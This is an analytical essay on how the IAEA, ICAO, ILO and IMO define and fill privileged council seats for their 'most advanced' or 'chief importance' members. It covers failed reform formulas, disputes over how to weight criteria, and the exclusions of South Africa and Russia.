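The 1963 amendment added only elected seats, for Latin America and for Africa and the Middle East. Argentina had wanted two more designated seats instead, one of them for Latin America. That would have given both Argentina and Brazil a designated seat, but Argentina found little support and withdrew the idea.

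A broader review began in 1969, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had given the agency much more inspection work. During it, the United States said that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". The figure probably counts Argentina and Brazil separately, because eleven states had held the ten "most advanced" seats by then.

Pakistan argued that if the Board had to have permanent seats, they should be made official and limited to the nuclear-weapon states. The NPT defines these as states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967, so the proposal would have tied permanent seats to a fixed cutoff date. It would also have rewarded countries for having the weapons that the treaty was meant to limit. The proposal won little support. The United Arab Republic (Egypt) also wanted to reserve seats for the nuclear-weapon states, except China, and to fill the rest of the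 Board by region.

The winning version developed from an Italian proposal. It abolished the three seats for producers and suppliers and raised the number of leading members from five to nine. This added only two "most advanced" seats, because fewer areas then needed a member of their own. The original five leading members had covered three areas, leaving five areas that each needed a member, for a total of ten. With nine leading members, India and Japan could qualify in the first step, so only three areas needed an extra member, for a total of twelve.

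Delegates could see where the two new seats would go. Before the vote, Poland objected to the assignment of "two additional permanent seats" to Western Europe, and the Soviet bloc tried to reduce the nine seats to seven. The General Conference approved the amendment in 1970 by 54 votes to nine, with 13 abstentions. The Board had not yet formally judged which states were the most advanced, but the delegates had chosen the number of seats to fit the states they wanted to admit. When the amendment came into force in 1973, the Board designated West Germany and Italy.

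Members made room for China in the same way. The People's Republic joined the agency in 1984, and members regarded it as entitled to a designated seat. Under the existing limit of nine, the Board would have had to drop a current holder to include it. The Board instead recommended raising the limit to ten, "unanimously and even without any discussion", and the General Conference agreed the same year. Japan already represented the Far East, so the change created exactly one seat and no holder had to leave.

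The sources disagree about the timing. Mayhew puts China in a designated seat from 1984, although the amendment did not take effect until 1990. *Years in Review*, an IAEA chronology (Wedekind 1997), appears to date the Board's growth from 34 to 35 members to 1987. If China did sit from 1984, the Board either applied the amendment early or gave China one of the existing nine designated seats for a few years.

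Developing countries had been asking for more elected seats since 1977 without success. Canada nevertheless questioned whether it was proper to reopen the subject so soon after the Board had agreed to a seat for China. Adding elected seats was much harder than adding one for China, a powerful newcomer whose claim nobody disputed, because many states wanted the few seats and states in each area watched what other areas would gain.

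### Why South Africa lost its seat and got it back

In 1977 the Board did replace a designated member, South Africa, which had held the seat for Africa since 1957. The reasons South Africa's critics gave were mostly political. In 1975, 24 states, among them Egypt, Nigeria and India, protested against its designation in a declaration that the IAEA circulated as *A Communication from the Alternate to the Delegate of the United Republic of Cameroon* (1975). They pointed out that the UN General Assembly had suspended South Africa from its work, and asserted that other African countries also met the criteria in Article VI. But the article gives an area's seat to its single most advanced member, and the 24 states did not name an African country that was more advanced than South Africa.

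A year later the General Conference asked the Board to review the designation. Its resolution, the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), condemned apartheid, called the South African government unfit to represent Africa, and stated that South Africa had no nuclear co-operation with the rest of the continent. This implies a duty that is not in the text of Article VI, which requires an area's designated member to be the most advanced there but does not require it to represent its neighbours.

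The Board then designated Egypt. The IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1977), a memorandum to that year's General Conference, confirms that it did so under the "most advanced" clause. The memorandum's list of continuing members omits South Africa, but it gives no reason for the change. Egypt still had a year left in an elected seat, and Senegal was elected to fill it. In the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1978), Zaire's delegate welcomes Egypt's replacement of South Africa and argues that the Board should reflect the number of states in Africa, but he does not compare the two countries' technology.

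The decision is hard to defend on technical grounds. According to the IAEA, the Director General told the General Conference in 1979 that South Africa had a reactor that had been under agency inspection since 1965 and two nuclear power plants due to start up in 1981. It was also a major uranium producer. Egypt had a small research reactor and no power plants. A stronger objection to South Africa, which the 1976 resolution did not raise, was that it was pursuing nuclear weapons. *Atoms, apartheid, and the agency* (van Wyk, 2014) describes this as contrary to the IAEA's statute.

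South Africa returned to the Board after apartheid ended. Minty, its governor there, dates his appointment to 1995. In *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, now attributes the seat to the country's "advanced nuclear infrastructure". The African seat has therefore changed hands twice, and neither change followed another country taking the technical lead.

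The Board has treated Russia differently since its invasion of Ukraine, designating it again in June 2026 for 2026–27. The EU (2026) told the Board that it was "unacceptable" for a designated member to keep violating another member's territorial integrity, but acknowledged that the decision was based on the technical criterion in Article VI. South Africa's critics had persuaded the Board to go beyond that criterion. Russia is also a far more important nuclear supplier than South Africa was, and excluding it would harm the agency more. The vague wording allowed the Board to remove a state for its conduct, but the Board has done so only to a country with few allies.

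### Attempts to measure advancement

In 1969 Belgium made the first serious attempt to replace "most advanced" with something measurable. It had claimed a seat in 1956 as a producer of uranium, which came from the Congo. The Congo became independent in 1960, and Belgium's 1969 proposal argued on different grounds. It called for three categories of seats, based on installed nuclear power capacity, activity in the fuel cycle (such as making or reprocessing fuel), and wider interests in or contributions to nuclear technology. Governments could look up the first and estimate the second, but the third was about as vague as "most advanced".

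In 1977 the argument spread to the elected seats. The United States said that technical advancement and financial support for the agency should count alongside geography. Niger replied that it would be "absurd" if Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, which included the principal uranium producers, could not make themselves heard. Both sides could cite a kind of nuclear capability, and the statute mentions technology and uranium production in the same sentence but does not specify how to weigh them.

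Spain's 1982 proposal was the most precise. It would have set the number of seats by dividing the agency's membership by an agreed factor, the same for every area, and adding one designated seat. Designated seats would go to the members with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, using figures the agency had verified. Spain expected 20 states to qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987, on a Board of roughly 43.

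The proposed formula measured generating capacity, which leaves out uranium mining, research and enrichment, so Australia would have scored zero. The formula would also have enlarged the Board and given more seats to countries with power reactors, including Spain. Developing countries largely ignored it and kept asking for more elected seats.

By 1985 Spain was proposing a fixed number of designated seats for each area, totaling 20 on a Board of 44. In 1986 Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden backed another plan for a 44-member Board, with 17 designated seats. Seven of these were for Western Europe, exactly enough for Britain, France, West Germany and the four sponsors. Belgium had said in response to Spain's plan that no reform could succeed unless it preserved the "blocking third" in two-thirds votes. A blocking third on a full Board of 44 is 15 votes, fewer than the number of designated members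 under either plan. The United States thought that a Board of this size would struggle to reach consensus, and the Soviet Union saw no good reason for such a radical change.

A working group chaired by Brazil tested six ways of dividing the Board among the areas in 1988. They used each area's:

- number of member states
- population
- nuclear power development
- nuclear research capability
- production of source materials
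- assessed financial contributions

The group concluded that the analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor" as the standard for an ideal Board. It was looking for a fair division of the whole Board, which has to reflect geography as well as capability, and no single number can reflect both. But it did not show that a single number would fail to identify the ten most advanced states. The only concrete result was a decision to open two of the Board's committees to other members, which did not require an amendment.

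The last attempt, which went furthest, began in December 1994, when the Board set up a group to consult on Article VI. According to the IAEA, representatives of 61 states came to the group's first meeting the following February, where they were given an informal paper on criteria for designation. From June 1995 a separate expert group developed a list of criteria and indicators. The Board's chair reported that the criteria had "a fair measure of support" by 1997, but the experts could not agree on how to weight them.

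Weights matter because they can decide the winner. Suppose that two countries are competing for one area's seat, and that each scores between 0 and 1 on two indicators:

| | Power generation | Uranium production | Score if both count equally | Score if power counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Country B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Country B wins if the indicators count equally, but raising the weight of power generation by ten percentage points gives the seat to country A. Both countries could accept the indicators and the data but still disagree about the weights, and each could work out beforehand which weights would favour it. Technical experts cannot settle this with better data, because the disagreement is about what the Board should value.

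In April 1997 the chair proposed a compromise package. The Board would adopt the indicators as non-binding guidelines, without weights. The package would also enlarge the Board to 41, assign every member to an area, and abolish the worldwide "most advanced" category. Its parts could take effect only together. The African Group and Morocco proposed their own amendments, and the package failed. Mayhew finds no comparable attempt since. The outgoing Board still has no agreed indicators, even non-binding ones.

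### The stalled 1999 amendment and Iran's complaint

The Board came under pressure to expand mainly because the agency's membership grew. In 1957 the Board included 23 of the agency's 60 members, or 38 per cent. By 2025 it included 35 of about 180, or 19 per cent. African and Asian states led the campaign for more elected seats, while the United States, Britain and Canada doubted that a larger Board would work as well.

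In 1999 the General Conference finally approved a Board of 43, with 18 designated members instead of 13 and 25 elected members instead of 22. The compromise gave five of the eight new seats to designated members, although the argument had started over a shortage of elected seats.

By 2025, 68 members had accepted the amendment, but it needed two-thirds of the membership, which was then 120. Only eight of the 68 had accepted since 2017, about one a year. The threshold rises as states join the agency, and it had gone up by 24 since 2007, so at these rates the amendment will never take effect.

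As a second condition, the Board and the General Conference must each approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list that places every member in one of the eight areas. Arab states did not want the list to put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia before a regional peace settlement. No list has reached a vote, and members that belong to no area still cannot stand for election.

Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried to join a group for more than 30 years. It got into the Far East group only after threatening to run against the Philippines for an elected seat in 2025. The Board could have designated Kazakhstan as one of the ten leading members, because designation does not depend on a state's area and the criterion expressly includes source materials such as uranium. The Board did not do so, which suggests that the reference to source materials now has little effect on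 whom it designates.

Since 2015 Iran has objected to the designated seats themselves. It told the General Conference that the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states left the Conference, the more representative body, subordinate to a Board that most members could never join. Britain answered in 2017 that the Board was the agency's "highest policy-making body". In 2019 the United States said the 1999 amendment was the appropriate way to change the Board's composition.

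"Quasi-permanent" is a fair description of the holders in the table above, even though Iran has its own reasons to want a weaker Board, since the Board has repeatedly called on it to co-operate with inspectors. "Self-perpetuating" is only partly right, because the designated members need elected members' votes and South Africa lost its seat. Britain's reply was to defend the Board's authority, but it did not address how the Board chooses its members. The United States relied on an amendment that is not going to take effect, and that would raise the designated members' share of the Board from 37 to 42 per cent if it did.

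## Who counts as a state "of chief importance in air transport"?

Each government decides for itself which states qualify when it votes in ICAO's secret ballot. For almost fifty years the results were as stable as the IAEA's, but in 2022 ICAO's members did not re-elect Russia, one of the bigger countries in aviation.

### How the Assembly elects the Council

Article 50 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, sets the size of the Council and has the Assembly elect all of it every three years. Under Article 50(b), the Assembly must give "adequate representation" to three classes of state:

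- **Importance:** states "of chief importance in air transport"
- **Facilities:** other states that contribute most to the facilities that international flights rely on, such as airports and air traffic control
- **Geography:** other states whose election ensures that every major region has a place on the Council

The Convention does not fix how many seats each class gets. According to ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Four Additional Member States* (2026), the Assembly sets a maximum for each class at the start of the session. It then holds three elections, first for states of chief importance in air transport, then for those that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and finally for those that ensure geographic representation. From 2004 to 2019 it allotted these classes eleven, twelve and thirteen seats, respectively.

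A state nominates itself for an importance or facilities seat by notifying the Secretary General in writing within 48 hours of the session's opening. It doesn't have to submit traffic figures or any other evidence. If it loses in the importance class, it automatically becomes a candidate in the facilities class unless it has asked not to. If it loses there too, it can still enter the geographic election a few days later.

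Each state can vote for as many candidates as there are seats, and a candidate needs votes from a majority of the states voting. When there are only as many candidates as seats, the states therefore decide on each candidate separately, and a candidate can lose without having a rival. For example, if 171 states vote on eleven candidates for eleven seats, each state can vote for all eleven, but any candidate with fewer than 86 votes loses.

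### What "chief importance" might mean

Neither Article 50 nor the election rules define "of chief importance in air transport", and ICAO's public guide to the elections only repeats the phrase. In *Membership Criteria for the ICAO Council* (1981), Tourtellot, a lawyer at the US Civil Aeronautics Board, asked whether it meant states with the most far-flung airlines, the most international passengers or the largest manufacturing industry. He thought the drafters had relied on the overlap between these measures and left voters to choose an interpretation.

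Governments had more precise options in 1944. The United States proposed a Council of fifteen, with nine seats assigned to countries by name: two each for itself, the Soviet Union and the British Commonwealth, and one each for Brazil, China and France. The other six would have gone to regions. The Soviet Union did not attend the conference and did not join the Council until 1971, so its two seats would have stood empty until then.

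Australia wanted to divide importance into four elements: the largest operators, the "users", the countries that had pioneered aviation, and those that contributed to aircraft design and engineering. Voters could have checked most of these against evidence, but a country that pioneered aviation before 1944 will always have done so, and a seat reserved on that ground could never move to a newcomer. Portugal suggested choosing states with "the largest development in civil aviation", which Tourtellot thought could reward fast growth instead of size. The conference chose the vaguer phrase "of chief importance in air transport".

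### The importance class from 1947 to 2025

The table shows the importance class for every election since 1947 except those of 1950 and 1953. In those two years there were no more candidates than seats on the whole Council, and the Assembly held a single ballot.

| Election | Seats | Candidates | Members that joined or left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 8 | 11 | First members: Belgium, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Mexico, Netherlands, United States |
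| 1956 | 8 | 15 | Australia and Sweden joined; Belgium and Mexico left |
| 1959 | 8 | 13 | Denmark replaced Sweden |
| 1962 | 9 | 9 | Italy joined; Norway replaced Denmark |
| 1965 | 9 | 9 | West Germany joined; the Netherlands left; Sweden replaced Norway |
| 1968 | 9 | 9 | Japan joined; Sweden left |
| 1971 | 9 | 10 | Soviet Union joined; Australia left |
| 1973 (one added seat) | 10 | 1 | Netherlands joined |
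| 1974 | 10 | 11 | Australia joined; the Netherlands left |
| 1977–2001 | 10 | 10 | No change |
| 2004 | 11 | 11 | China joined |
| 2007–2019 | 11 | 11 | No change |
| 2022 | 11, cut to 10 | 11 | Russia left |
| 2025 | 11, cut to 10 | 11 | No change |

Some of the early changes mean little, because Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which share an airline, took turns in a single Council seat. But until 1974 a member could also lose its place to a competitor. When the Soviet Union first stood in 1971, ten states competed for nine seats, and Australia came last. Australia stayed on the Council by winning a facilities seat, and in 1974 it returned to the importance class, taking the Netherlands' place.

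In all seventeen elections from 1977 to 2025, the importance class had as many candidates as seats, so none of its seats were contested. Nine of its ten current members have won every election since 1974, which makes them de facto permanent.

ICAO's records contain no explanation of why other governments stopped trying, but those governments had little to gain. A facilities seat has the same term and vote as an importance seat, and its holder can be re-elected in the same way. India, Egypt and Mexico have held facilities seats for decades. A government that challenged Italy or Australia would risk offending an influential state and would gain only a more prestigious category.

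China stood for election in the facilities class every time from 1974 to 2001. The Council then grew from 33 to 36 members, and in 2003 the Assembly gave two of the new seats to facilities and one to geography. In 2004 it moved one seat from facilities to the importance class, and China moved to that class too. As at the IAEA, a powerful newcomer joined the leading states without displacing any of them.

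### The busy states that never stand

Several countries with large aviation industries have never been in the importance class. Dubai had the world's busiest airport for international passengers every year from 2014 to 2024, and India has the third-largest domestic market. The next table shows when some of the most plausible outsiders last stood for an importance seat and where they sit now.

| State | Last stood in the importance class | Present class |
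|---|---|---|
| India | 1956 | Facilities |
| Spain | 1956 | Facilities |
| Mexico | 1959 | Facilities |
| Singapore | Never | Facilities |
| Qatar | Never | Geography |
| South Korea | Never | Geography |
| Türkiye | Never | Geography |
| United Arab Emirates | Never | Geography |

Italy is probably the weakest member by airline traffic. Its national airline, Alitalia, stopped flying in October 2021, and a smaller company replaced it. A year later, at least 147 states voted for Italy as a state of chief importance. Turkish Airlines alone carries several times as many passengers as Alitalia's successor.

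Other measures give a different list. Italy ranks higher by airport passengers, because so many tourists visit. Brazil, unlike the United Arab Emirates, has a major manufacturer of passenger jets. Tourtellot noticed in 1981 that the most striking thing the steadiest members shared was their domination of the market for commercial aircraft. That would still help to explain why Brazil and Canada hold seats, but not why Australia does.

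Traffic figures show that the class no longer matches traffic, the measure that "air transport" most naturally suggests, but they cannot prove that ICAO's members have picked the wrong states. The Emirates and Türkiye have never stood for election in this class, so the members have not rejected either country in favour of Italy.

### Tourtellot's proposal

Tourtellot used Australia to show how loosely the voters applied the criterion. The country made almost no aircraft, lay far from the main routes and carried fewer passengers than most western European countries. He thought it succeeded because its size and isolation made it depend on flying and because it had helped found ICAO. He found it remarkable that the voters had not demoted Australia in favour of a state such as China. Australia kept its place when China joined the group 23 years later.

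Candidates also made claims that had little to do with Article 50. In 1977 Czechoslovakia sought to keep a facilities seat by citing its aircraft industry and its "moral right" as a founding member, but it lost. Tourtellot thought Czechoslovakia had usually reached the Council because voters wanted a second country from the Soviet bloc, although Europe already had plenty of seats.

His main complaint was that the newer states had to compete for seats in the geographic class. African states made up a third of the world's countries by 1981, but they were shut out of the importance class for historical reasons, and most were in the wrong location to qualify for the facilities class. Neighbouring states, such as those in Central America and North Africa, began to agree on joint candidates. This improved their chances but also let a few governments settle in private what the Assembly was supposed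 to decide.

He proposed a new Article 50(b) with two classes. One would cover states of chief importance, split equally between leaders in aviation technology and manufacturing and leaders in air transport services. The other would represent regions. He would have abolished the facilities class because modern aircraft rarely needed to stop and refuel, which made countries along a route less important.

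The size of the Council would follow from a formula:

- **Total seats:** 20 per cent of ICAO's membership, up to a ceiling of 35
- **Importance seats:** 40 per cent of the Council, split equally between technology and transport
- **Regional seats:** the rest

Twenty per cent of today's 193 members is about 39, so the ceiling of 35 seats would apply. Fourteen seats would be allocated by importance, seven for each half, and 21 by region. In 1980 the Assembly filled 12 of 33 seats, or 36 per cent, on geographic grounds. Tourtellot's plan would have raised the regional share to 60 per cent and given more states access to the importance class, including, he expected, India.

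Dividing the importance class is the best part of the plan. A country that builds aircraft and a country that runs a huge airline contribute different things, and voters would no longer have to decide which matters more. But Tourtellot did not attach a measure to either half, so voters would still have decided in secret what counted as leadership. His draft set a capability threshold only for joint candidacies, which required the states to share an airline that carried at least two-thirds of their carriers' international traffic.

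Tourtellot expected no identifiable group of states to oppose the change. He probably underestimated opposition from the regular holders of facilities seats, such as Argentina and Egypt, which would have had to compete for promotion or run against their whole region. ICAO's members kept all three classes of seat, and the Council has since grown past his ceiling.

### How Russia lost its seat

Russia was one of eleven candidates for the eleven chief-importance seats in the 2022 election. FlightGlobal reports that Russia received 80 votes when it needed 86. The other ten candidates each received between 147 and 152.

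The result left one seat unfilled. Russia asked for another vote, and the Assembly's president, Poppy Khoza of South Africa, called the situation "unprecedented". According to Aviacionaldia's *Russia loses its seat on the ICAO Council* (2022), France's representative answered that "if we don't like the result, we don't ask for another vote".

Russia had a better procedural argument than this reply suggests. Under Rule 60, if too few candidates get a majority, "there shall be another ballot" among those that failed. Russia was the only one that failed, so on a literal reading the Assembly should have voted on it again. Instead, the Assembly reduced the importance seats to ten and raised the geographic seats from thirteen to fourteen, which left no importance seat to fill and so no reason for a second ballot.

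ICAO describes this as an exceptional decision not meant to set a precedent. A second ballot seems unlikely to have changed the result unless some governments had changed their minds or stayed away. Russia did not stand in the facilities or geographic elections that year, and all fourteen candidates for the geographic seats won.

In September 2025 Russia ran again and received 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke*. The Assembly again refused a repeat vote and moved the seat to the geographic class. This time Russia went on to stand in the other two elections. Each had one more candidate than seats, and Russia lost both.

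About 47 per cent of voting states supported Russia in both 2022 and 2025, although its transport ministry said that support was growing. Russia gained seven votes, but more states took part. A threshold of 86 means that 170 or 171 states voted in 2022, and a threshold of 93 means that 184 or 185 voted in 2025.

### Did the voters judge importance or conduct?

Russia's opponents talked almost entirely about its conduct. Ukraine told the 2022 Assembly that the invasion had destroyed airports and runways, and recalled the Malaysia Airlines flight that a missile shot down over Ukraine in 2014. ch-aviation's *Russia loses ICAO governing council re-election bid* reports that governments also accused Russia of breaking the Chicago Convention by registering aircraft that were already registered abroad. By 2025, Russia was also accused of jamming satellite navigation signals, which it denies. The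 US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called the Russians "the most aggressive abuser and violator" of international agreements.

Russia based its objection partly on its importance to aviation. Its aviation regulator called the 2022 vote "political and temporary" and pointed to the country's contribution to civil aviation. Its delegation had complained that some states were using ICAO "as an instrument of political pressure". In 2025 the transport ministry added that leaving Russia out damaged the organisation's authority and effectiveness.

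The evidence strongly suggests that Russia lost the vote because of its conduct, though the ballot is secret, so voters' motives can only be inferred. Sanctions and airspace bans had cut Russian airlines off from much of their international business, which gave grounds to argue that Russia was no longer of chief importance. But the loss of traffic cannot explain why Russia got little more than half as many votes as Italy. Russia also wasn't overtaken and replaced by another country, since the Assembly gave the seat to a different class.

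The removal was compatible with Article 50(b), which requires the Assembly to give "adequate representation" to states of chief importance as a group but does not entitle any state to a seat because of its importance. Ten such states could well be adequate representation.

Some of the charges also concerned rules that the Council oversees. A state that jams navigation signals endangers the flights that ICAO exists to protect, so jamming is a more relevant reason for exclusion than apartheid was when the IAEA's Board dropped South Africa. But Russia controls the airspace over a vast part of Eurasia and, as a member of ICAO, still has a duty to apply the standards that the Council adopts. Keeping it off the Council gives it less say in those standards, and perhaps less reason to follow them.

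The voting rules made the removal easy. A government could secretly support all ten other candidates and leave Russia's name blank, without having to back a rival. Every member of the class faces the same risk, because nothing in the treaty protects its seat. In 1980, when only ten states stood for ten importance seats, the United States was never close to losing, but it came last with 107 of 127 votes, while France had 122.

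ICAO's members can therefore remove a capable state that most of them have turned against, but a more capable state is very unlikely to replace a declining one because the elections are uncontested.

### Four more seats in 2026

In 2016 the ICAO Assembly adopted an amendment to enlarge the Council from 36 members to 40. It came into force on 12 June 2026, once 128 states had ratified it. The Assembly fixes the required number of ratifications when it adopts an amendment, so the number does not rise as new members join. This helps to explain why the enlargement took ten years while the IAEA's 1999 amendment is still not in force.

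The Council advised the Assembly to fill all four seats in the geographic class, "to better observe" Article 50(b). The Assembly elected Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye at an extraordinary session on 20 November 2026 (Thome, *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council*, 2026). Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026).

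Two of the four could have argued for a seat based on their capability in air transport. Ethiopia has Africa's largest airline. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Türkiye, Uluslararası Sivil Havacılık Örgütü Konsey üyeliğine seçildi*, Türkiye's transport minister presented the result as a sign of his country's strong position in civil aviation. Yet Türkiye's foreign ministry announced that the country had won its seat "from the European region". A major air transport state can still find it easier to join the Council through geographic representation.

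Russia did not stand for election to the ICAO Council. In UNN's *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО* (2026), Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, says that those who undermine aviation safety cannot be responsible for ensuring it.

The importance class now has ten of the Council's 40 seats, or 25 per cent, compared with eight of 21, or 38 per cent, in 1947. The Council's advice on the four new seats applies only until the next full election in 2028, when the Assembly will have to divide all 40 seats among the three classes. If the Assembly restores the eleventh importance seat, Russia could try for it again, and so could India or the United Arab Emirates. If it keeps the number at ten and any of them stands against the present holders, the class will have its first contested election since 1974.

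## How have other treaties written and applied such criteria?

ICAO's members vote by secret ballot on an undefined criterion. Some other treaties leave voters less discretion, and the treaty on deep-sea mining even sets percentages of world consumption. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has used such a criterion the longest. Its wording is as vague as ICAO's, but its members began arguing over statistics in the organization's first year.

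### How the ILO calculated "industrial importance"

The International Labour Organisation (ILO) sets international labour standards. Its Governing Body controls the ILO's staff and appoints its Director-General. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) gives the Governing Body 56 members. Governments hold 28 of the seats, including ten for the states "of chief industrial importance", and employers and workers hold the rest.

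The clause dates from the Paris Peace Conference of 1919. Britain wanted the five great powers on the League of Nations Council to have permanent seats at the ILO too. Belgium's delegate, Emile Vandervelde, did not think winning the war qualified a state for a permanent seat, and the conference instead reserved eight seats for the leading industrial states. Gidney, in *The Development Dichotomy*, describes how a committee in London tried to turn this criterion into a score.

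The committee chose seven measures. Four were of sheer size: industrial population, horsepower used in industry, length of railways and tonnage of the merchant fleet. The other three were relative: industrial workers as a share of the population, horsepower per head, and railway length for each square kilometre of territory. On every measure the leading state received 100 points and the others received points in proportion. The committee then doubled the points for industrial population, horsepower and the merchant fleet, and added everything up. India's score, for example, was:

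2 × (61.5 + 10.7 + 1.0) + 92.3 + (9.05 + 0.9 + 3.8) = 252.45

The 92.3 is for railways, and the last bracket holds the three relative measures.

The committee had picked the first eight states without this method. Its British member, Malcolm Delevingne, admitted that it lacked the data in 1919 and had chosen the states "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance". They were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Belgium and Switzerland. The committee justified including Switzerland by its historic role in labour regulation and Japan partly by its status as a great power. When the United States stayed out, the Governing Body gave the American seat to Denmark, which scored less than half as much as India in later calculations.

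India protested within days of the first selection. India was a British colony with its own ILO membership, and British officials led its delegation, so a seat for India would also give the British Empire another voice. Its complaint was nevertheless sound. The table shows the states around the cut-off, using figures the ILO published in 1921, which exclude the United States. The last column shows the result if all seven measures had counted equally.

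| State | Points for size | Points for relative measures | Committee's score (rank) | Score with equal weights (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 39.7 | 209.9 | 274.4 (6) | 249.6 (5) |
| Japan | 110.2 | 59.2 | 254.2 (7) | 169.4 (10) |
| India | 165.5 | 13.8 | 252.5 (8) | 179.3 (9) |
| Switzerland | 22.5 | 176.4 | 213.5 (9) | 198.9 (7) |
| Norway | 30.6 | 150.9 | 207.1 (10) | 181.5 (8) |

India and Japan got their seats because of the double weighting. With equal weights, Switzerland and Norway would have got them instead. The IAEA's experts faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they agreed on which indicators to use but not on how to weight them.

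The ranking also depended on how the measures were combined. If the committee had ranked the states on each measure and added the ranks, India would have come eleventh, behind Sweden, Czechoslovakia and the Netherlands. Definitions affected the ranking too. The ILO's statisticians counted 8 million industrial workers in India, leaving out artisans and most farm labour. India at first claimed 20 million, and later 12 million plus 25.8 million in agriculture. Poland, which had little access to the sea, wanted the merchant fleet dropped as a measure and submitted figures that put itself eighth.

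India's delegation also ridiculed the relative measures by imagining a model state in the garden of the League's headquarters, with an industrial population that fitted on one chair and a total population that needed two. The delegation calculated that this state would rank as the world's fourth industrial power under the committee's system.

The statistician Corrado Gini drew up eight new criteria, including migration, net production and foreign trade. The committee reviewing India's complaint thought them better than the old ones, but found the data for them too hard to collect and kept the old criteria for the time being.

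The 1919 text, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Organisation (Art. 387 to 399)*, gave the League Council the final decision. In September 1922 the Council gave seats to India and Canada at the expense of Switzerland and Denmark. The French member conceded that "the man in the street" would call India a greater industrial state than Sweden, and the Council's report acknowledged that political considerations had played a part. The Council's list, according to *The League of Nations*, a newspaper report of the time in Papers Past, was Germany, Britain, France, Belgium, India, Canada, Italy and Japan. The Council may have decided on impressions, as Gidney argues, but these were exactly the top eight states in the committee's index.

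An ILO commission then proposed cutting the reserved seats from eight to six, because nobody disputed the top six. The Conference, the ILO's plenary, kept all eight by a vote of 62 to 8. An amendment adopted in 1953 raised the number to ten (text in FCDO, *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation Instrument of Amendment, 1953*, 1961).

### Who decides at the ILO now, and the amendment that would end the seats

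Today the ILO's Governing Body decides, "as occasion requires", which states are of chief industrial importance. An impartial committee must consider the question first. A state that disagrees can appeal to the Conference, but the Governing Body's list applies until the Conference rules. The IAEA's statute and the Chicago Convention have no comparable appeal.

In 1983 the ILO replaced its mixture of measures with nominal gross domestic product (GDP) alone. This ended the argument over weights, but GDP measures the whole economy, including banks and farms, while the treaty refers to industry. The present holders are Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States.

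The treaty sets no timetable for checking the list, so the members have to decide to reopen it. They did so in spring 2026. According to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026), the Governing Body ordered a new determination, asked for a proposal on appointing a committee of experts, and put the decision on its agenda for November 2026.

Most members had voted long before, in 1986, to abolish the ten seats. MFAT's *Instrument for the Amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation*, a New Zealand government record, gives the vote as 352 to 44. The amendment would double the Governing Body to 112 seats, 56 of them for governments. Its text, in Tractatenblad's *Statuut van de Internationale Arbeidsorganisatie* (1987), distributes 54 of those 56 among four regions by a formula that gives equal weight to the number of states,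 their population and their economic activity. No region may have fewer than 12 seats or more than 15. Africa would start with 13 and the Americas with 12, while Asia and Europe would alternate between 15 and 14. Because of these limits, the choice of weights could shift only a seat or two, which probably made the weights easier to agree on than the IAEA's.

Forty years later, the amendment is still not in force. Article 36 of the ILO's constitution requires ratification by two-thirds of the members, including five of the ten that hold the reserved seats, so six of the ten can preserve those seats by not ratifying. By 2024, only India and Italy had ratified out of the ten. In 2021 the Conference asked for annual reports on efforts to complete the ratification, and in spring 2026 the Governing Body took note of the latest one.

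### Shipping and seaborne trade at the IMO

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) regulates the safety of ships and the pollution they cause. Its Assembly elects a Council of 40 by secret ballot every two years. The IMO lists three classes of seat:

- **Class (a):** ten states with "the largest interest in providing international shipping services"
- **Class (b):** ten with "the largest interest in international seaborne trade"
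- **Class (c):** twenty others with special interests in shipping or navigation, whose election will ensure that every major region has a place

Putting carriers and their customers in separate classes was sensible. Australia exports enormous quantities of ore and coal but owns few of the ships that carry them. It can sit in class (b) without competing against Greece, which has a huge fleet and sits in class (a).

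The word "interest" is broad. Liberia and Panama have the world's largest ship registers, but foreigners own most of the ships. Greece and Japan own far more tonnage than they register. All four are in class (a), and the treaty does not require candidates to submit figures on registration or ownership.

The IMO's founding treaty used a stricter phrase for its Maritime Safety Committee, reserving at least eight of the fourteen places for "the largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the Assembly did not elect Liberia or Panama, which ranked third and eighth in the world by registered tonnage. Their opponents argued that ships with foreign owners should not count. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion, and in June 1960 the Court advised, by nine votes to five, that "largest" referred to registered tonnage and that voters could not pass over a state that met the test.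 The Assembly dissolved the committee in 1961 and formed a new one with both states on it. Voters had thought the clause let them use their judgement, but the Court could overrule them because the phrase referred to a ranking that anyone could look up. A court would have much less basis for overruling a choice made under "largest interest". Members dropped the safety committee's criterion in 1978, when they opened the committee to every state.

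Russia's recent defeats show how voters use that freedom in Council elections. In 2023 Russia failed to win a class (a) seat, and Liberia joined the class. A paper in the Council of the EU's records, written for the 2025 Assembly, attributes Russia's defeat to concern about Russian actions that undermined maritime safety and security. Russia stood again in November 2025 and came last of eleven candidates for ten seats, while each of the others received more than 140 votes, according to Peachey's *Russia fails in bid to return to IMO top table* (2025). Marine Link's *2026-2027 IMO Council Elected* (2025) reports that Britain's transport department said it had lobbied other members to keep Russia out.

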